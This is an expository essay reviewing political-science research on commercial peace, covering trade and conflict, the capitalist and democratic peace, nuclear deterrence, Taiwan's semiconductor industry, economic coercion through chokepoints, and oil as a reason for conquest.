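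In *Economic interdependence and the likelihood of war*, Hover, Buchenrieder and Sokolsky (2025) reviewed studies published between 1977 and 2022 and concluded that researchers had neglected moderators, the conditions that make an effect stronger or weaker. Ito's result suggests that democracy is one moderator, and the existing relationship between two states may be another. In *The Glue of Peace*, a 2026 conference paper, Hoon Lee divides relations from 1901 to 2016 into rivalry, a cold peace without open hostility, and a warm peace with active cooperation. Lee found that trade seldom ended a rivalry, but once hostility had faded, it helped a cold peace become a warm one and made renewed conflict less likely.

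Lee's explanation is that rivals expect hostility to interrupt their trade (a failure of condition 4) and see dependence on each other as a weakness. If so, an average over all pairs of countries will overstate how much trade can do for peace between bitter enemies and understate how much it does between countries that have recently made peace.

### Air freight as a natural experiment

The best way to test whether trade causes peace would be to increase trade between some countries at random. In *The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to approximate this with the spread of air transport, using data for 1962 to 2014. Ahsan and colleagues applied the same logic to Atlantic storms.

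Long-range jets and dedicated freight planes made air transport much cheaper from the 1960s onward. Because of geography, this helped trade between some pairs of countries far more than others. *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, a CSIS publication by Christopher Meissner, who co-wrote the study, and Philip Luck, gives two examples. A ship from Lithuania to Iraq travels 14,000 km through the Suez Canal, while the direct air route is less than 3,000 km. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so air transport changed little between them. The study tests whether pairs whose trade gained most from air transport, like Lithuania and Iraq, became less likely to clash relative to pairs like Germany and Norway.

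When air transport doubled the trade between two countries, the probability of a militarized conflict between them fell by roughly 30%, and the conflicts that did occur were less intense. The two governments were also less likely to see each other as threatening rivals, which fits Lee's findings if trade mainly stops new rivalries from forming. The largest reductions were in East and Southeast Asia, led by China, South Korea, Thailand, Myanmar and the Philippines.

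A second test uses the Soviet Union's 1985 decision to open more of its airspace, which shortened flights between western Europe and East Asia. Trade between the two regions rose sharply, and the result was again that trade reduced conflict.

King warned in 2001 that a proportional change means little unless the underlying risk is known, since a doubling could be a rise from one in a billion to two in a billion. The table below applies a 30% reduction to base rates from other data. The first two rows use Martin and colleagues' rates for 1950 to 2000, and the last uses Thoenig's rate for 1816 to 2014.

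| Event | Yearly risk | Yearly risk if trade doubles | Chance within 50 years | Chance within 50 years if trade doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute, all pairs | 0.45% | 0.32% | 20% | 15% |
| Dispute, pairs within 1,000 km | 5.0% | 3.5% | 92% | 83% |
| War, pairs within 1,000 km | 0.16% | 0.11% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Doubling trade would prevent about one dispute every 740 years between an average pair of countries, and about one every 67 years between neighbours. The row for war assumes that trade reduces wars by the same proportion as lesser disputes, and the fifty-year figures assume that every pair faces the same risk every year. But a few pairs account for much of the fighting. Thoenig counts 38 disputes between India and Pakistan that involved force or war, while at least 381 of the 526 pairs of nearby countries have had no dispute. Most pairs therefore have much less to gain than the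 averages suggest, and a few have much more.

The 30% figure is nearly four times the effect implied by Ito's coefficient. One reason could be that errors in trade statistics make ordinary estimates too small, which a natural experiment can correct. The experiment may also capture more than trade. It is valid only if air transport affects conflict through trade alone, but planes also carry tourists, students, migrants and diplomats. Söderlund (2020), in *The Importance of Business Travel for Trade*, attributes the increase in trade after the Soviet airspace opened largely to easier business travel. If meeting foreigners makes people less hostile, as Montesquieu believed, some of the reduction in conflict may come from these meetings rather than from trade.

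The timing of the Soviet decision also makes the result harder to interpret. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and relations between the Cold War blocs soon improved for many other reasons. The test compares pairs of countries that gained shorter flights with pairs that did not. This removes the effect of changes common to all countries, but the end of the Cold War affected some pairs more than others. The main test has less of this problem because it relies on several decades of change in transport. However, pairs with a huge difference between their sea and air routes, such as Lithuania and Iraq, which share no border, are seldom the most likely to fight.

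CSIS concludes that broad efforts to reduce dependence on other countries will, on average, make conflict more likely. If the effect works equally in both directions, halving trade would raise the risk of conflict by about 43%. But the study measures what happened when cheaper transport increased trade, usually without either government intending to change the relationship. A government that cuts trade because it fears its partner also changes what both sides expect, so the increase in risk could be larger than 43%. It could also be smaller if the two were already hostile and trade was doing little to restrain them. A comparison between pairs of countries also can't show what would happen if all countries traded more with everyone at once, the change that worried Martin and colleagues.

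### From disputes to great-power war

Most of the disputes behind these results fell well short of full-scale war. In the data of Martin and colleagues, 19% were displays of force, 62% were uses of force short of war, and 19% were wars. The figure for wars overstates the evidence, because the data pair every member of a coalition with every enemy. If fifteen countries fight one opponent, a single war produces fifteen observations a year.

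Trade could affect small clashes and large wars differently. It might deter a government from sending a patrol boat but make no difference when leaders think their country's survival is at stake. Trade could also increase the number of disputes while reducing the number of wars, since, as Monteiro and Debs argue, a state may make more threats if it thinks its rival depends too heavily on trade to fight back. When Martin and colleagues repeat their analysis for wars alone, the calming effect of trade between the two countries is larger. That is encouraging for the theory, but their main sample contains only 134 dyad-years of war, and the effect of trade with third countries is no longer statistically significant.

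Great powers make up a tiny part of the data. Martin and colleagues add a control for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and find that their results barely change. The control accounts for the five having more disputes than other countries, but it still assumes that trade affects them in the same way. The data used by Ito and by Feng and colleagues end in 2014, eight years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

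Even with perfect data, it would be hard to test whether trade prevents war among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, because they form only ten pairs. From 1954, after the Korean War, to 2014, these pairs provide 610 dyad-years without a war. If each pair had faced the same yearly risk of war as an average pair of neighbours, 0.16%, there would have been a 37% chance of seeing no war. If trade had cut that risk by 30%, the chance would have been 50%, so the absence of war is only weak evidence that trade had an effect.

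## Capitalism, democracy or nuclear weapons as the cause of great-power peace

No two great powers have fought a full-scale war against each other since China and the United States stopped fighting in Korea in July 1953. The previous section estimated the odds of such a gap from the risk of war between ordinary neighbours, but great powers used to fight each other more often than that. They fought seven wars between 1815 and 1945, or about one every 19 years, counting Japan as a great power by 1904 and leaving out smaller clashes. If wars had continued to occur at random at that rate, the chance of 73 years without one would be about 2%. But four of the seven fell between 1853 and 1871, and treating those four as a single episode raises the chance to 10%, so luck is still a possible explanation.

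The political scientist Bear Braumoeller argued in *Only the Dead* (2019) that war has not been in long-term decline. Adjusting for the number of pairs of states able to fight each other, he found that states used force increasingly often until the end of the Cold War and less often afterwards. He found no sign that wars, once begun, had become less likely to grow very deadly. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, calculated in 2018 that the peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before anyone could tell it apart from chance. Both studied wars between states of every size, so the gap between great-power wars could be more than chance even if they are right. Braumoeller's finding about deadliness still suggests that the next great-power war could be as large as the last ones.

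### Three versions of the capitalist peace

The capitalist peace is the claim that markets, capital flows or private property explain peace between rich states better than trade volume or elections do. On this view, two countries could be at peace while buying little from each other. Stuart Bremer found in 1992 that countries with advanced economies were less likely to fight each other, and that this mattered more than democracy. But most readers were more interested in his findings on democracy and the balance of power.

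Gartzke revived the idea in 2007, arguing that development makes territory less worth conquering (conditions 1 and 2). He therefore expected rich states to fight their neighbours less over territory. But wealth also pays for ships and aircraft, so he expected rich states to fight distant countries more over policy. In his account, whether they fight over policy depends on how far their interests differ, which he measured by their votes at the United Nations.

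He also relied on the idea that financial markets can signal a government's resolve. Suppose a country's threat scares investors into withdrawing money, which costs the country 6. A government that values the disputed prize at 10 will keep up the threat, and one that values it at 3 will back down. The opponent can watch the markets, work out which kind of government it faces, and offer suitable terms. This addresses Fearon's problem of private information, but a country that stops capital from leaving can't send this signal.

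Michael Mousseau, another political scientist, explains peace by how people earn a living. In many poor societies, people rely on a patron or faction for work and safety, and learn to follow its leaders and distrust outsiders. Where people depend on contracts with strangers, they need a state that enforces contracts impartially. Mousseau argues that they come to prefer equal law at home, which favours democracy, and a secure world market, which favours peace. He measured reliance on contracts by how much life insurance people buy, since buyers must trust a company to pay out after they die. In his data for most countries from 1961 to 2001, only sharing a border had a stronger link with conflict than this measure did, and democracy had no effect of its own.

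Life insurance may be a poor measure, though. The researchers who supplied Mousseau's data found that income, inflation and bank development predict how much life insurance a country buys, while the rule of law does not. So his measure could reflect wealth more than trust. His theory is also not an argument for small government. Wright (2025), in *War! What Is It Good For?*, notes that Mousseau calls these economies "social markets" and includes the Scandinavian welfare states.

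McDonald looks at how governments pay for war. A government that owns oil wells, railways or factories can fund an army from their profits, while one that relies on taxing private owners has to bargain with them. McDonald thinks relying on taxes also makes a government's promises easier to believe (condition 5), because it can't rearm quickly without taxpayers' consent. Wright cites McDonald's findings that governments with more publicly owned assets are more willing to enter military conflicts. He also cites a study that attributes the long peace between French settlers on the Bay of Fundy and the Mi'kmaq to a lack of state support for raids.

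*American Grand Strategy and the Liberal Peace*, the first chapter of McDonald's 2009 book, describes how the United States has long promoted both democracy and trade abroad in the hope of facing fewer enemies. McDonald concludes that it should put economic liberalisation first, because the capitalist peace has historically been stronger than the democratic peace.

The simplest evidence is a 2005 study by Gartzke that used an index of economic freedom. According to Wright, the least free countries had a 7% chance of a militarized dispute, while the freest had less than a 1% chance. But war also makes economies less free, since governments at war ration goods and take over industries. Wright mentions that economic freedom fell in both Russia and Ukraine in 2022.

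### Did capitalism get democracy's credit, or the reverse?

The democratic peace is the finding that democracies have rarely or never fought wars against each other. Kant argued that citizens who bear the burdens of a war will hesitate to start one. Later writers added that democracies are used to settling quarrels by law and compromise, so they are less afraid that another democracy will attack without warning. Democracies do have lesser clashes, as in the 1970s, when British frigates and Icelandic patrol boats rammed each other over fishing rights even though both countries were in NATO.

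In 2007 Gartzke tested whether capitalism could explain the peace between democracies, using disputes from 1950 to 1992. With the usual controls, two democracies were less likely to clash than other pairs of states. Once he added financial openness, development and similarity of interests, democracy no longer had a statistically significant effect. He concluded that democracies had kept the peace because they tended to be capitalist.

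Dafoe (2011), in *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace*, found that Gartzke's result depended on three questionable choices. The most serious was his measure of financial openness, which came from the International Monetary Fund and so excluded everything before 1966 and the observations for certain communist countries. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 pairs of democracies have 2 disputes, 1,000 pairs of a democracy and a non-communist autocracy have 4, and 500 pairs of a democracy and a communist state have 10. The two kinds of mixed pair combined have disputes 4.7 times as often as the democratic pairs. Without the communist states, the ratio falls to 2, which is much harder to detect. The Soviet Union never joined the Fund, so the missing observations probably included its whole confrontation with the United States.

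Dafoe also objected to Gartzke's regional controls, which compare countries mostly with others in their own part of the world, and to how he allowed for time. Studies usually allow for time because two countries that have been at peace for decades tend to stay at peace. The regional controls are easier to defend than the missing data, because western Europe could be peaceful for many reasons unrelated to elections. But if democracy is part of why the region is peaceful, the controls hide some of its effect.

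Gartzke and Joseph Hewitt had already tested the argument on different data in 2010. Militarized disputes include incidents that a ship's captain or a border guard may have started, so they studied international crises, in which national leaders make the decisions. They also found that free markets, development and similar interests accounted for the peace between liberal states. This answers the worry that the 2007 result came from trivial incidents, but crises are rarer than disputes, so there is less evidence for separating the effects of capitalism and democracy. Commenting on this study and others, Bruce Russett thought capitalism probably does help to prevent conflict, but alongside democracy, and he doubted that researchers would ever find a single cause.

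Scholars then debated whether the democratic peace would last. Gartzke and Weisiger (2012), in *Permanent Friends?*, argued that countries unite against those unlike themselves. When autocracies are numerous and strong, democracies unite against a common threat. As democracies multiply, that threat fades and they have more reason to quarrel with each other. Dafoe, Oneal and Russett, in *The Democratic Peace*, reported the opposite, that democracies became more peaceful towards each other as their share of all states grew after 1816. *Built to last* (2016) found errors in a later version of Gartzke and Weisiger's tests and reported that, once these were corrected, a strong community of democracies reduced violence around the world.

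In *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* (2021), Kosuke Imai and James Lo ask how strong an overlooked cause would have to be to account for the democratic peace. Their method dates back to the debate over smoking. Suppose pairs that are not both democratic go to war ten times as often as democratic pairs. For border quarrels to explain the difference, they would have to be at least ten times as common among the pairs that are not both democratic. If they were only three times as common, they could produce at most a threefold difference. Imai and Lo calculate that the overlooked cause would need to be 47 times as prevalent in democratic pairs as in others. They describe the democratic peace as at least five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer.

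That figure applies to wars, which are so rare that it depends on a handful of cases. With another common measure of democracy, the data contain no wars between democracies, so the ratio is infinite. For militarized disputes, which Gartzke studied, the ratio is only about 2.4 or 2.6. None of the market variables is strong enough to explain even that gap over the whole period, though financial openness could explain it in the 1980s on one measure of democracy. Capitalism is therefore a serious rival explanation for why democracies have fewer minor clashes with each other, but a much weaker one for why they don't go to war. Several causes together might explain more than any one alone.

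### Nuclear weapons and the Cold War

Most great-power pairs fall outside both theories. During the Cold War, Britain, France, the United States, the Soviet Union and China formed ten pairs. Three of these consisted of capitalist democracies, and the other seven each included at least one communist state.

Trade can't explain why the United States and the Soviet Union avoided war with each other. Before 1972 the Soviet Union usually bought well under 1% of American exports, and even in the late 1970s, after large grain sales, it bought only about 2%. Copeland's argument about expected trade covers only 1972 to 1974. By then the two countries had already come through crises over Berlin and Cuba with almost no trade to lose.

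Nuclear deterrence explains this more easily, because it raises the expected losses from war (condition 3) far above those in the earlier examples. In the first section, attack was worth 180 and shaky trade only 42, so the attacker went to war. If war also brings a 5% chance of a nuclear strike that would cause a loss of 5,000, attack is worth 180 − 250 = −70. The attacker then prefers peace even without trade. Deterrence works only if some of the victim's weapons would survive a surprise attack. Otherwise each side, like Fearon's gunslingers, has a reason to shoot first. This is partly why the superpowers spent heavily on submarines and hidden or hardened missiles.

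Nuclear deterrence does not explain all of the record. The United States had a nuclear monopoly until 1949 and a large advantage for years afterwards, but it did not attack the Soviet Union. China fought American troops in Korea when it had no nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed countries have also fought each other. Soviet and Chinese troops killed dozens of each other's soldiers on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought a small war at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Neither conflict grew into a full-scale war.

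John Mueller, an American political scientist, has long argued that nuclear weapons were not needed to keep the peace between the superpowers. In his view, the Second World War had already shown both of them that another such war would be ruinous, and the Soviet Union never planned to conquer western Europe by force. But the First World War had been ruinous too, and it did not prevent the Second. Mueller is also sceptical of the capitalist peace, because he thinks capitalism makes people peaceful only if they already value prosperity above glory and believe that exchange is the way to prosper.

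Even if deterrence did keep the peace, that doesn't show it is safe. If the risk of nuclear war were 1% a year, or about one war a century, there would still have been a 48% chance of no nuclear war from 1953 to 2026. In 1962 President Kennedy thought the chance of war over Cuba was between one in three and even.

### American dominance and rules against conquest

Realists often credit the United States with the peace among its allies, because it protected them and could discipline those that used force against its wishes. When Britain and France invaded Egypt in 1956, the United States refused to help Britain through a run on the pound until Britain agreed to withdraw. McDonald himself moved some way towards this view in 2015, arguing that great powers built the order in which other states became democratic and peaceful. Imai and Lo tested a version of this view by checking which countries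 had a defence pact with a great power, and found that this factor was also far too weak to explain away the democratic peace.

American dominance is a good explanation for peace between France and Germany, but a weaker one for peace with the Soviet Union, which the United States could not dominate. It fits the years after 1991 better, when no other state could expect to win a major war against the United States.

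Others think governments came to regard conquest as illegitimate. Fifteen states signed the Kellogg–Briand Pact in August 1928, renouncing war as a tool of policy, and most others joined later. In 1945 the UN Charter banned the use of force against another state's territory. The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro calculate that states conquered an average of about 295,000 square kilometres a year between 1816 and 1928, and about 15,000 a year after 1948. But by 1928 the European empires had already taken most of the land that was easy to take. The rule alone also can't have restrained the superpowers much, since both sent troops into smaller countries to install or protect friendly governments.

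### Why the causes are hard to separate

After 1945 western Europe and Japan became richer, more democratic and more open to each other's goods and money, while the United States defended them with nuclear weapons. A regression can separate these causes only if some countries had one without the others. A few did, such as India, which was democratic but poor and unaligned, and Singapore, which grew rich on trade under a single dominant party. But they are not great powers, and most of them had few opportunities to fight one another.

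The causes also affect each other. *Does the Capitalist Peace Exist?* (2011) points out that if economic freedom or the prosperity it brings produces democracy, the democratic peace is part of the capitalist peace. In that case, a study that holds democracy constant removes some of the effect of capitalism. Mueller would say instead that peace gives capitalism the chance to grow. The statistical dispute between Gartzke and his critics can't settle which is right, because either order would produce much the same pattern of rich, democratic and peaceful countries.

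### What each explanation implies for China and the United States

The theories disagree more about China and the United States than they do about western Europe:

| Explanation | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Gartzke's capitalist peace | Growth makes land less valuable to China, but its capital controls weaken market signals, and the two governments want different things |
| Mousseau's contract economy | Little protection until more Chinese people rely on contracts that an impartial state enforces |
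| McDonald's private property | Higher risk, because the Chinese state owns the largest banks and energy firms |
| Democratic peace | No protection while China remains a one-party state |
| Nuclear deterrence | Full-scale war is very unlikely, but smaller clashes are possible |
| American dominance | Risk grows as China catches up |
| Rules against conquest | Weak protection for Taiwan, which China regards as its own territory |

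Nuclear deterrence is the most reassuring of these explanations, and China has been strengthening its own deterrent. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had at least 600 nuclear warheads in early 2025, roughly twice as many as five years earlier. A larger force is harder to destroy in a first strike. It might also make Chinese leaders more confident that they could fight a limited war over Taiwan without the United States escalating.

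China and the United States trade far more than the Cold War superpowers did, so either nuclear deterrence or the fear of losing trade could explain a long peace between them. Researchers could learn more from a crisis. If Gartzke is right about capital markets, foreign investors would start to withdraw their money, and each government could judge the other's resolve by how much loss it accepted. China can limit capital outflows, which would reduce the loss but make its threats harder to interpret.

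## Production networks, knowledge economies and the value of conquest since 1990

Gartzke thinks development makes territory less worth conquering, yet Germany took far more from the rich countries it occupied than from the poor ones. Both could be true if rich economies have changed since the 1940s, as the political scientist Stephen Brooks argued in 1999. He accepted Liberman's argument that a ruthless occupier can suppress resistance in a modern society, and that new technology helps police as well as rebels. But he thought production in the most advanced countries had changed so much that an occupier would gain much less than before, even from an obedient population.

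### One stage of a chain

An invader could once capture nearly everything needed to build cars by conquering one country with a car industry. Now the engine may come from one country and the transmission from another. An invader that captures only the transmission factory has to make the other parts itself or buy them abroad.

The conqueror could instead sell transmissions to the carmaker that used them before. Brooks expects the carmaker to keep buying for a while and then find another supplier, because fighting could damage the factory, sanctions could block the trade, and the new rulers might confiscate whatever the carmaker invested. If the carmaker owns the factory, it will probably stop making improvements, and the factory will soon be out of date.

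Conquest also drives away talent and money. The most skilled people usually find it easiest to leave, though Brooks does not rely heavily on this, since a fast and ruthless invader can close the borders. Money moves faster than people, and Iraqi troops who searched bank computers in Kuwait City in 1990 found that the deposits had already gone abroad.

Brooks thinks the loss of new investment matters more. New products are risky, and investors fund them only if they trust the government to let them keep the profits. An invader can't credibly promise this (condition 5), because no court or election restrains it. The invader can supply the capital itself, but that leaves less for its own firms. The invader also has trouble supervising skilled work. A guard can see whether a miner is digging, but can't tell whether an engineer is solving a problem or wasting time. Closer monitoring may not help,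 because it tends to make workers less innovative.

These losses build up slowly. In the first section's example, a conqueror extracted 30 a year and paid holding costs of 10, which made the prize worth 400. Suppose the amount extracted shrinks by 10% a year as investment dries up, and the conqueror leaves once the territory no longer covers its costs. The prize is then worth only about 84, less than the war's cost of 100, so attacking loses money even if victory is certain. But the first four years are still worth 59 to the conqueror, compared with 74 without the decline. Brooks's argument is therefore weaker against a conqueror who, like Germany in 1940, wants as much as possible within a few years.

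Firms can also get much of what they want abroad by buying it. By 1989 American companies owned a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations. Brooks thinks this helps explain why the United States did not want to conquer Canada. The explanation holds only as long as the host country continues to welcome foreign owners (condition 4).

### Where the argument applies

Brooks limited his claim to the most advanced economies, and within them mainly to industries that spend heavily on research. More than 90% of the alliances in which firms share research were in North America, western Europe and Japan. A country that depends on exporting oil or crops gets little protection. In *Producing Security* (2005), Brooks concludes that multinational production is a significant force for peace among the great powers but makes relations between developing countries somewhat worse.

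The book adds a military reason for restraint. Brooks finds that no state, not even a great power, can keep its weapons at the cutting edge without foreign suppliers and partners. A conqueror that frightens them off may weaken its own forces.

He had no good case for testing the argument about conquest, because no one has conquered a highly advanced economy since 1945 and Soviet-ruled eastern Europe was too far behind the West to provide a strong test. He also conceded that none of his arguments was decisive alone. His latest book, *The Political Economy of Security*, examines sixteen ways economic factors affect war, civil war and terrorism. According to Dartmouth's *New Books Network Podcast* (2026), he finds that trade and global manufacturing sometimes promote peace and sometimes harm it.

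### Taiwan's chip factories

People today most often apply this reasoning to Taiwan. China claims the island, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced computer chips.

An invader that took TSMC's plants undamaged would hold the buildings, machines, finished stock and perhaps many of the staff, but would lack much of what keeps the machines running. The finest chip patterns require equipment that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes and fully supports. Japanese companies supply essential materials, such as the compound used to polish silicon wafers, and hundreds of smaller firms also contribute, according to The National Interest's *In a Cross-Strait Scenario, Taiwan’s Semiconductors are Irrelevant*. Skilled workers might flee or join the army, and foreign technicians would go home. The plants could therefore become useless without anyone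 damaging them, unlike the factories and oil fields that occupiers took over in the last century, according to an article in the Milwaukee Independent.

A carmaker could replace Brooks's transmission factory with another supplier, but TSMC's customers have few alternatives for the best chips. If China could keep TSMC's plants running, it could charge very high prices or decide which countries got chips. The main obstacle is therefore the plants' foreign suppliers, whose governments would have to keep withholding supplies while their own economies ran short of chips.

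Many Taiwanese think the world's need for their chips protects them. Asia Times traces the phrase "silicon shield" to a 2000 article by the journalist Craig Addison, who argued that the United States would defend Taiwan to protect its supply of electronics. A newer version of the argument is that China will not attack because it gets about a third of its own chips from the island.

The American part of the shield may be weakening. In September 2025 the US commerce secretary proposed that half the chips America needs from Taiwan be made in the United States. Taiwan's vice premier refused, but under a trade deal announced in January 2026, Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in American production. If the new plants succeed, the United States will have less to lose from a Chinese conquest of Taiwan, and China will have less to capture.

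Taiwan's chip industry may never have done much to deter China. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that keeping unification possible matters more to China than the economic damage, so China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence. In a separate article, the Council says China would want Taiwan just as much if it were a poor farming society, which also makes the chips an unlikely motive for attack. The history supports this. China shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1954 and 1958, about three decades before TSMC was founded, and it did not invade Taiwan itself even before chips could have deterred it.

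Claus Aasholm, a semiconductor analyst, suggests that China might gain by destroying Taiwan's chip industry, though he has no evidence that it plans to. American export rules already bar Chinese companies from buying many of TSMC's best products, so China might fall less far behind if no one could buy them. The argument is weak if it considers only chips, because a war would also disrupt the trade on which China's exporters depend. In 2025 China exported about $1.2 trillion more in goods than it imported.

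China might also gain control of TSMC without invading Taiwan. The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes a scenario in which a Chinese blockade cuts TSMC's market value from $700 billion to $300 billion, and China then offers to buy 51% of the company and lift the blockade. The stake would cost about $153 billion, less than half its value before the blockade. The plants and staff would survive, and the United States would have to decide whether to fire first. Chinese forces practised blockading Taiwan's main ports in December 2025. Even after such a purchase, foreign governments could still stop parts and materials from reaching TSMC.

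Brooks's argument fits Taiwan's chip plants well, since an invader would probably get little use from them. It is much less useful for predicting whether China will attack, because China most wants the territory itself, and production networks can't reduce its value.

### Dependence as a weapon

The supply network that could leave an invader with idle factories also lets governments hurt each other without invading. Hirschman thought the less dependent trading partner gains this kind of power. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), he also described a supply effect, by which imports make a state stronger. Stockpiles of rare earths and attempts to make chips at home are current examples of the supply effect, according to an article on interest.co.nz.

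Hirschman's main example of influence was Germany in the 1930s, which, according to American Affairs, deliberately sought to dominate smaller and weaker states in trade. It bought their crops on good terms but often paid in credits that they could spend only in Germany. By 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. Germany could therefore have caused a disaster in Bulgaria by stopping the trade, with little harm to itself.

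Hirschman looked mainly at trade between pairs of countries. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) look at networks, which tend to develop hubs that almost everyone has to use. A state can use a hub against others only if it has the legal authority and institutions to do so. It can then watch what passes through the hub (their "panopticon effect") or cut others off (their "chokepoint effect"). The United States and its allies can do both with the messaging system that banks use to arrange international transfers. On the internet, the United States can collect information from the big companies, but it has no domestic institutions for ordering them to cut off whole countries.

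Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, two leading liberal theorists, expected such imbalances to shrink as other countries built alternatives. This can be slow, as it has been with chips and rare earths.

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them, including many foreign products that relied on American technology. Japan and the Netherlands restricted equipment sales in 2023. *Microchips and sneakers* (Zeng 2024) gives a reason for such controls. Trade gives both sides more to lose from fighting, but it can also make a weaker state strong enough to demand a better settlement later, which is Fearon's problem of shifting power. Zeng finds that trade in strategic goods loses its calming effect as the weaker side gets better at turning the gains into military power.

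The controls differ from the oil embargo of 1941 because Japan could capture oil wells in the Dutch East Indies, whereas China would not gain control of Dutch and Japanese equipment makers by taking Taiwan. The controls may still make China less confident of future trade, and so less restrained by the fear of losing it.

China has a chokepoint of its own. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets of car motors and missiles. In April 2025, as American tariffs on most Chinese goods climbed to 145%, China began to require export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Ford stopped a Chicago car plant for a week in May because it ran short of magnets. In October China announced much wider rules, which covered some foreign products containing even traces of its rare earths. Under a truce reached three weeks later, China suspended the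 new rules for a year, and the United States cut some tariffs and suspended a rule that would have extended its export controls to many more Chinese companies.

This outcome partly supports commercial peace theory, because each side could do the other serious harm and both retreated. But the dispute was itself about trade, and neither side was close to war. Aizenman and colleagues find that over the past decade governments have steadily moved from military confrontation towards economic coercion, which now makes up nearly twice as large a share of hostility between trading partners. That would be good news if sanctions replaced fighting, but they can also come before it, as they did in 1941.

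Using a chokepoint also gives the victim a reason to escape it. China withheld rare earths from Japan during a dispute in 2010, and Japan then paid for new mines in Australia, which reduced its dependence but did not end it. In January 2026 China banned exports to Japan of goods with military uses if they could strengthen Japan's armed forces, after Japan's prime minister suggested that an attack on Taiwan might justify a Japanese military response.

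### The price of depending less

Cutting trade with a rival reduces the rival's leverage but may also make war more likely. In *The Fragmentation Paradox*, Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025) try to measure this trade-off for the United States and China.

In their model, two leaders bargain over a dispute. Everyone knows how much consumption each country would lose in a war, but each leader also has private feelings about war, such as a hope of prestige. Each leader announces a total cost of war. If the announcements are compatible, the leaders settle, and the one with the higher announced cost concedes half the difference. As in the earlier model by Martin and colleagues, the talks can fail because both sides bluff, and the chance of peace rises with the square of the two countries' combined loss.

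What is new is the price of peace. On average, the country with more to lose concedes half the difference between the two losses. In the invented example below, peace is certain if the combined loss is at least 30% of consumption:

| Country A's loss in a war | Country B's loss in a war | Chance of peace | Average concession by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 100% | None |
| 15% | 12% | 81% | 1.5% |
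| 12% | 12% | 64% | None |

In the second row, A is the more dependent country and has to make concessions. If it reduces its dependence to match B's, it no longer concedes anything, but the chance of war rises from 19% to 36%. (The study's introduction says at one point that a larger combined loss raises the probability of escalation, but the equations show that it raises the probability of de-escalation. Mayer and colleagues repeat the slip in their December version.)

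The model, applied to trade data for 1995 to 2020, implies that in the mid-1990s China was conceding the equivalent of 0.2% of American consumption to keep the peace. As the United States came to rely more on Chinese goods, the gap between what the two countries would lose in a conflict closed, and by 2015 the implied concession had disappeared. The estimate is inferred from trade patterns, not from known Chinese concessions.

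Trade accounts for only a small part of the losses from war in these results. The estimated American loss peaked at 14.4% of consumption in 2014, but only about 1.3 percentage points of that was due to trade. The rest came from the assumption that war would damage each economy directly. The model leaves out nuclear weapons, and including them would make trade's share even smaller.

Mayer and colleagues calculate that the best American tariff on Chinese goods would be 13% if war were impossible, because a large buyer can push down the prices that foreign sellers receive. When they include the risk of war, the best tariff falls to 8%. They later describe both figures as increases in trade costs above the 2018 level. A 25% increase in trade costs would cut Chinese sales to the United States by about two-thirds and lower the chance of settling a dispute peacefully by about 3 percentage points.

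The 8% figure depends heavily on the assumption that talks had exactly a 100% chance of success in 2018, with no margin. The study assumes this because it has no direct evidence of how likely talks were to succeed. Any fall in the combined loss then creates some risk of war. But the 25% increase in trade costs lowers the combined loss by only about 1.5%. With a margin of 5%, the same increase would have created no risk, and the best tariff would have stayed close to 13%.

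The best tariff also returns to 13% if relations are so bad that the chance of peace is below 60%, because limiting the damage from a war then matters more than preventing one. The model's case against cutting trade is therefore clearest when two rivals are barely at peace, and governments seldom know whether they are in that position.

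## Oil, land and minerals as reasons for conquest, 1990 to 2026

An invader would probably get little use out of Taiwan's chip plants, but an oil field can keep producing under a new owner. Saudi Arabia's state oil company made about $161 billion in profit in 2022 with roughly 70,000 employees, or about $2.3 million per employee. Most of this wealth comes out of the ground, so condition 1 fails. Condition 2 is also in doubt, because the oil stays in place, a conqueror can guard or replace the few people who pump it, and refineries all over the world will buy it.

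It would seem to follow that states often go to war for oil, but researchers disagree about whether they do.

### Oil near a border

Francesco Caselli, Massimo Morelli and Dominic Rohner looked for a link between oil and war in *The Geography of Interstate Resource Wars* (2015) by measuring how far oil fields lie from the border between two countries. Many wars move a border only a little, so a field close to the border is easier to capture than one deep inland.

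In an invented example, each side would lose 20 by fighting a war, and the war would be equally likely to move the border 60 km in either direction. One country has an oil field worth 100, 50 km inside its border. Its neighbour has an even chance of capturing the field, so it can expect to gain 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 by attacking. If the field were 300 km from the border, the neighbour would lose 20 and gain nothing. It would also expect to lose 20 if it had an equally valuable field 50 km inside its own border, because it would be as likely to lose its own field as to capture the other.

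The data for the decades after the Second World War fit this reasoning. When one country had oil right by the border and the other had none, conflict was more than three times as likely as it was between neighbours without oil. Oil far from the border made little difference.

The effect of distance matters because oil can also lead to war in other ways, such as by paying for armies, which it does wherever the wells are. The study is therefore good evidence that governments quarrel over oil they might capture, but weaker evidence that they go to war for it, since most militarized disputes fall far short of war.

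### Why states seldom go to war for oil

Emily Meierding, an American political scientist, studied the supposed oil wars one at a time. In *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, the conclusion of her 2020 book *The Oil Wars Myth*, she finds that no state has started a war mainly to grab oil, which she calls a "classic" oil war, in almost a century. She counts fewer than twenty minor clashes over oil, or "spats", none of which escalated. In 2014, for example, Vietnam sent ships to confront a Chinese oil rig near the Paracel Islands, and China sent ships to protect it. If most clashes over oil are like this one, Meierding and Caselli's team can both be right.

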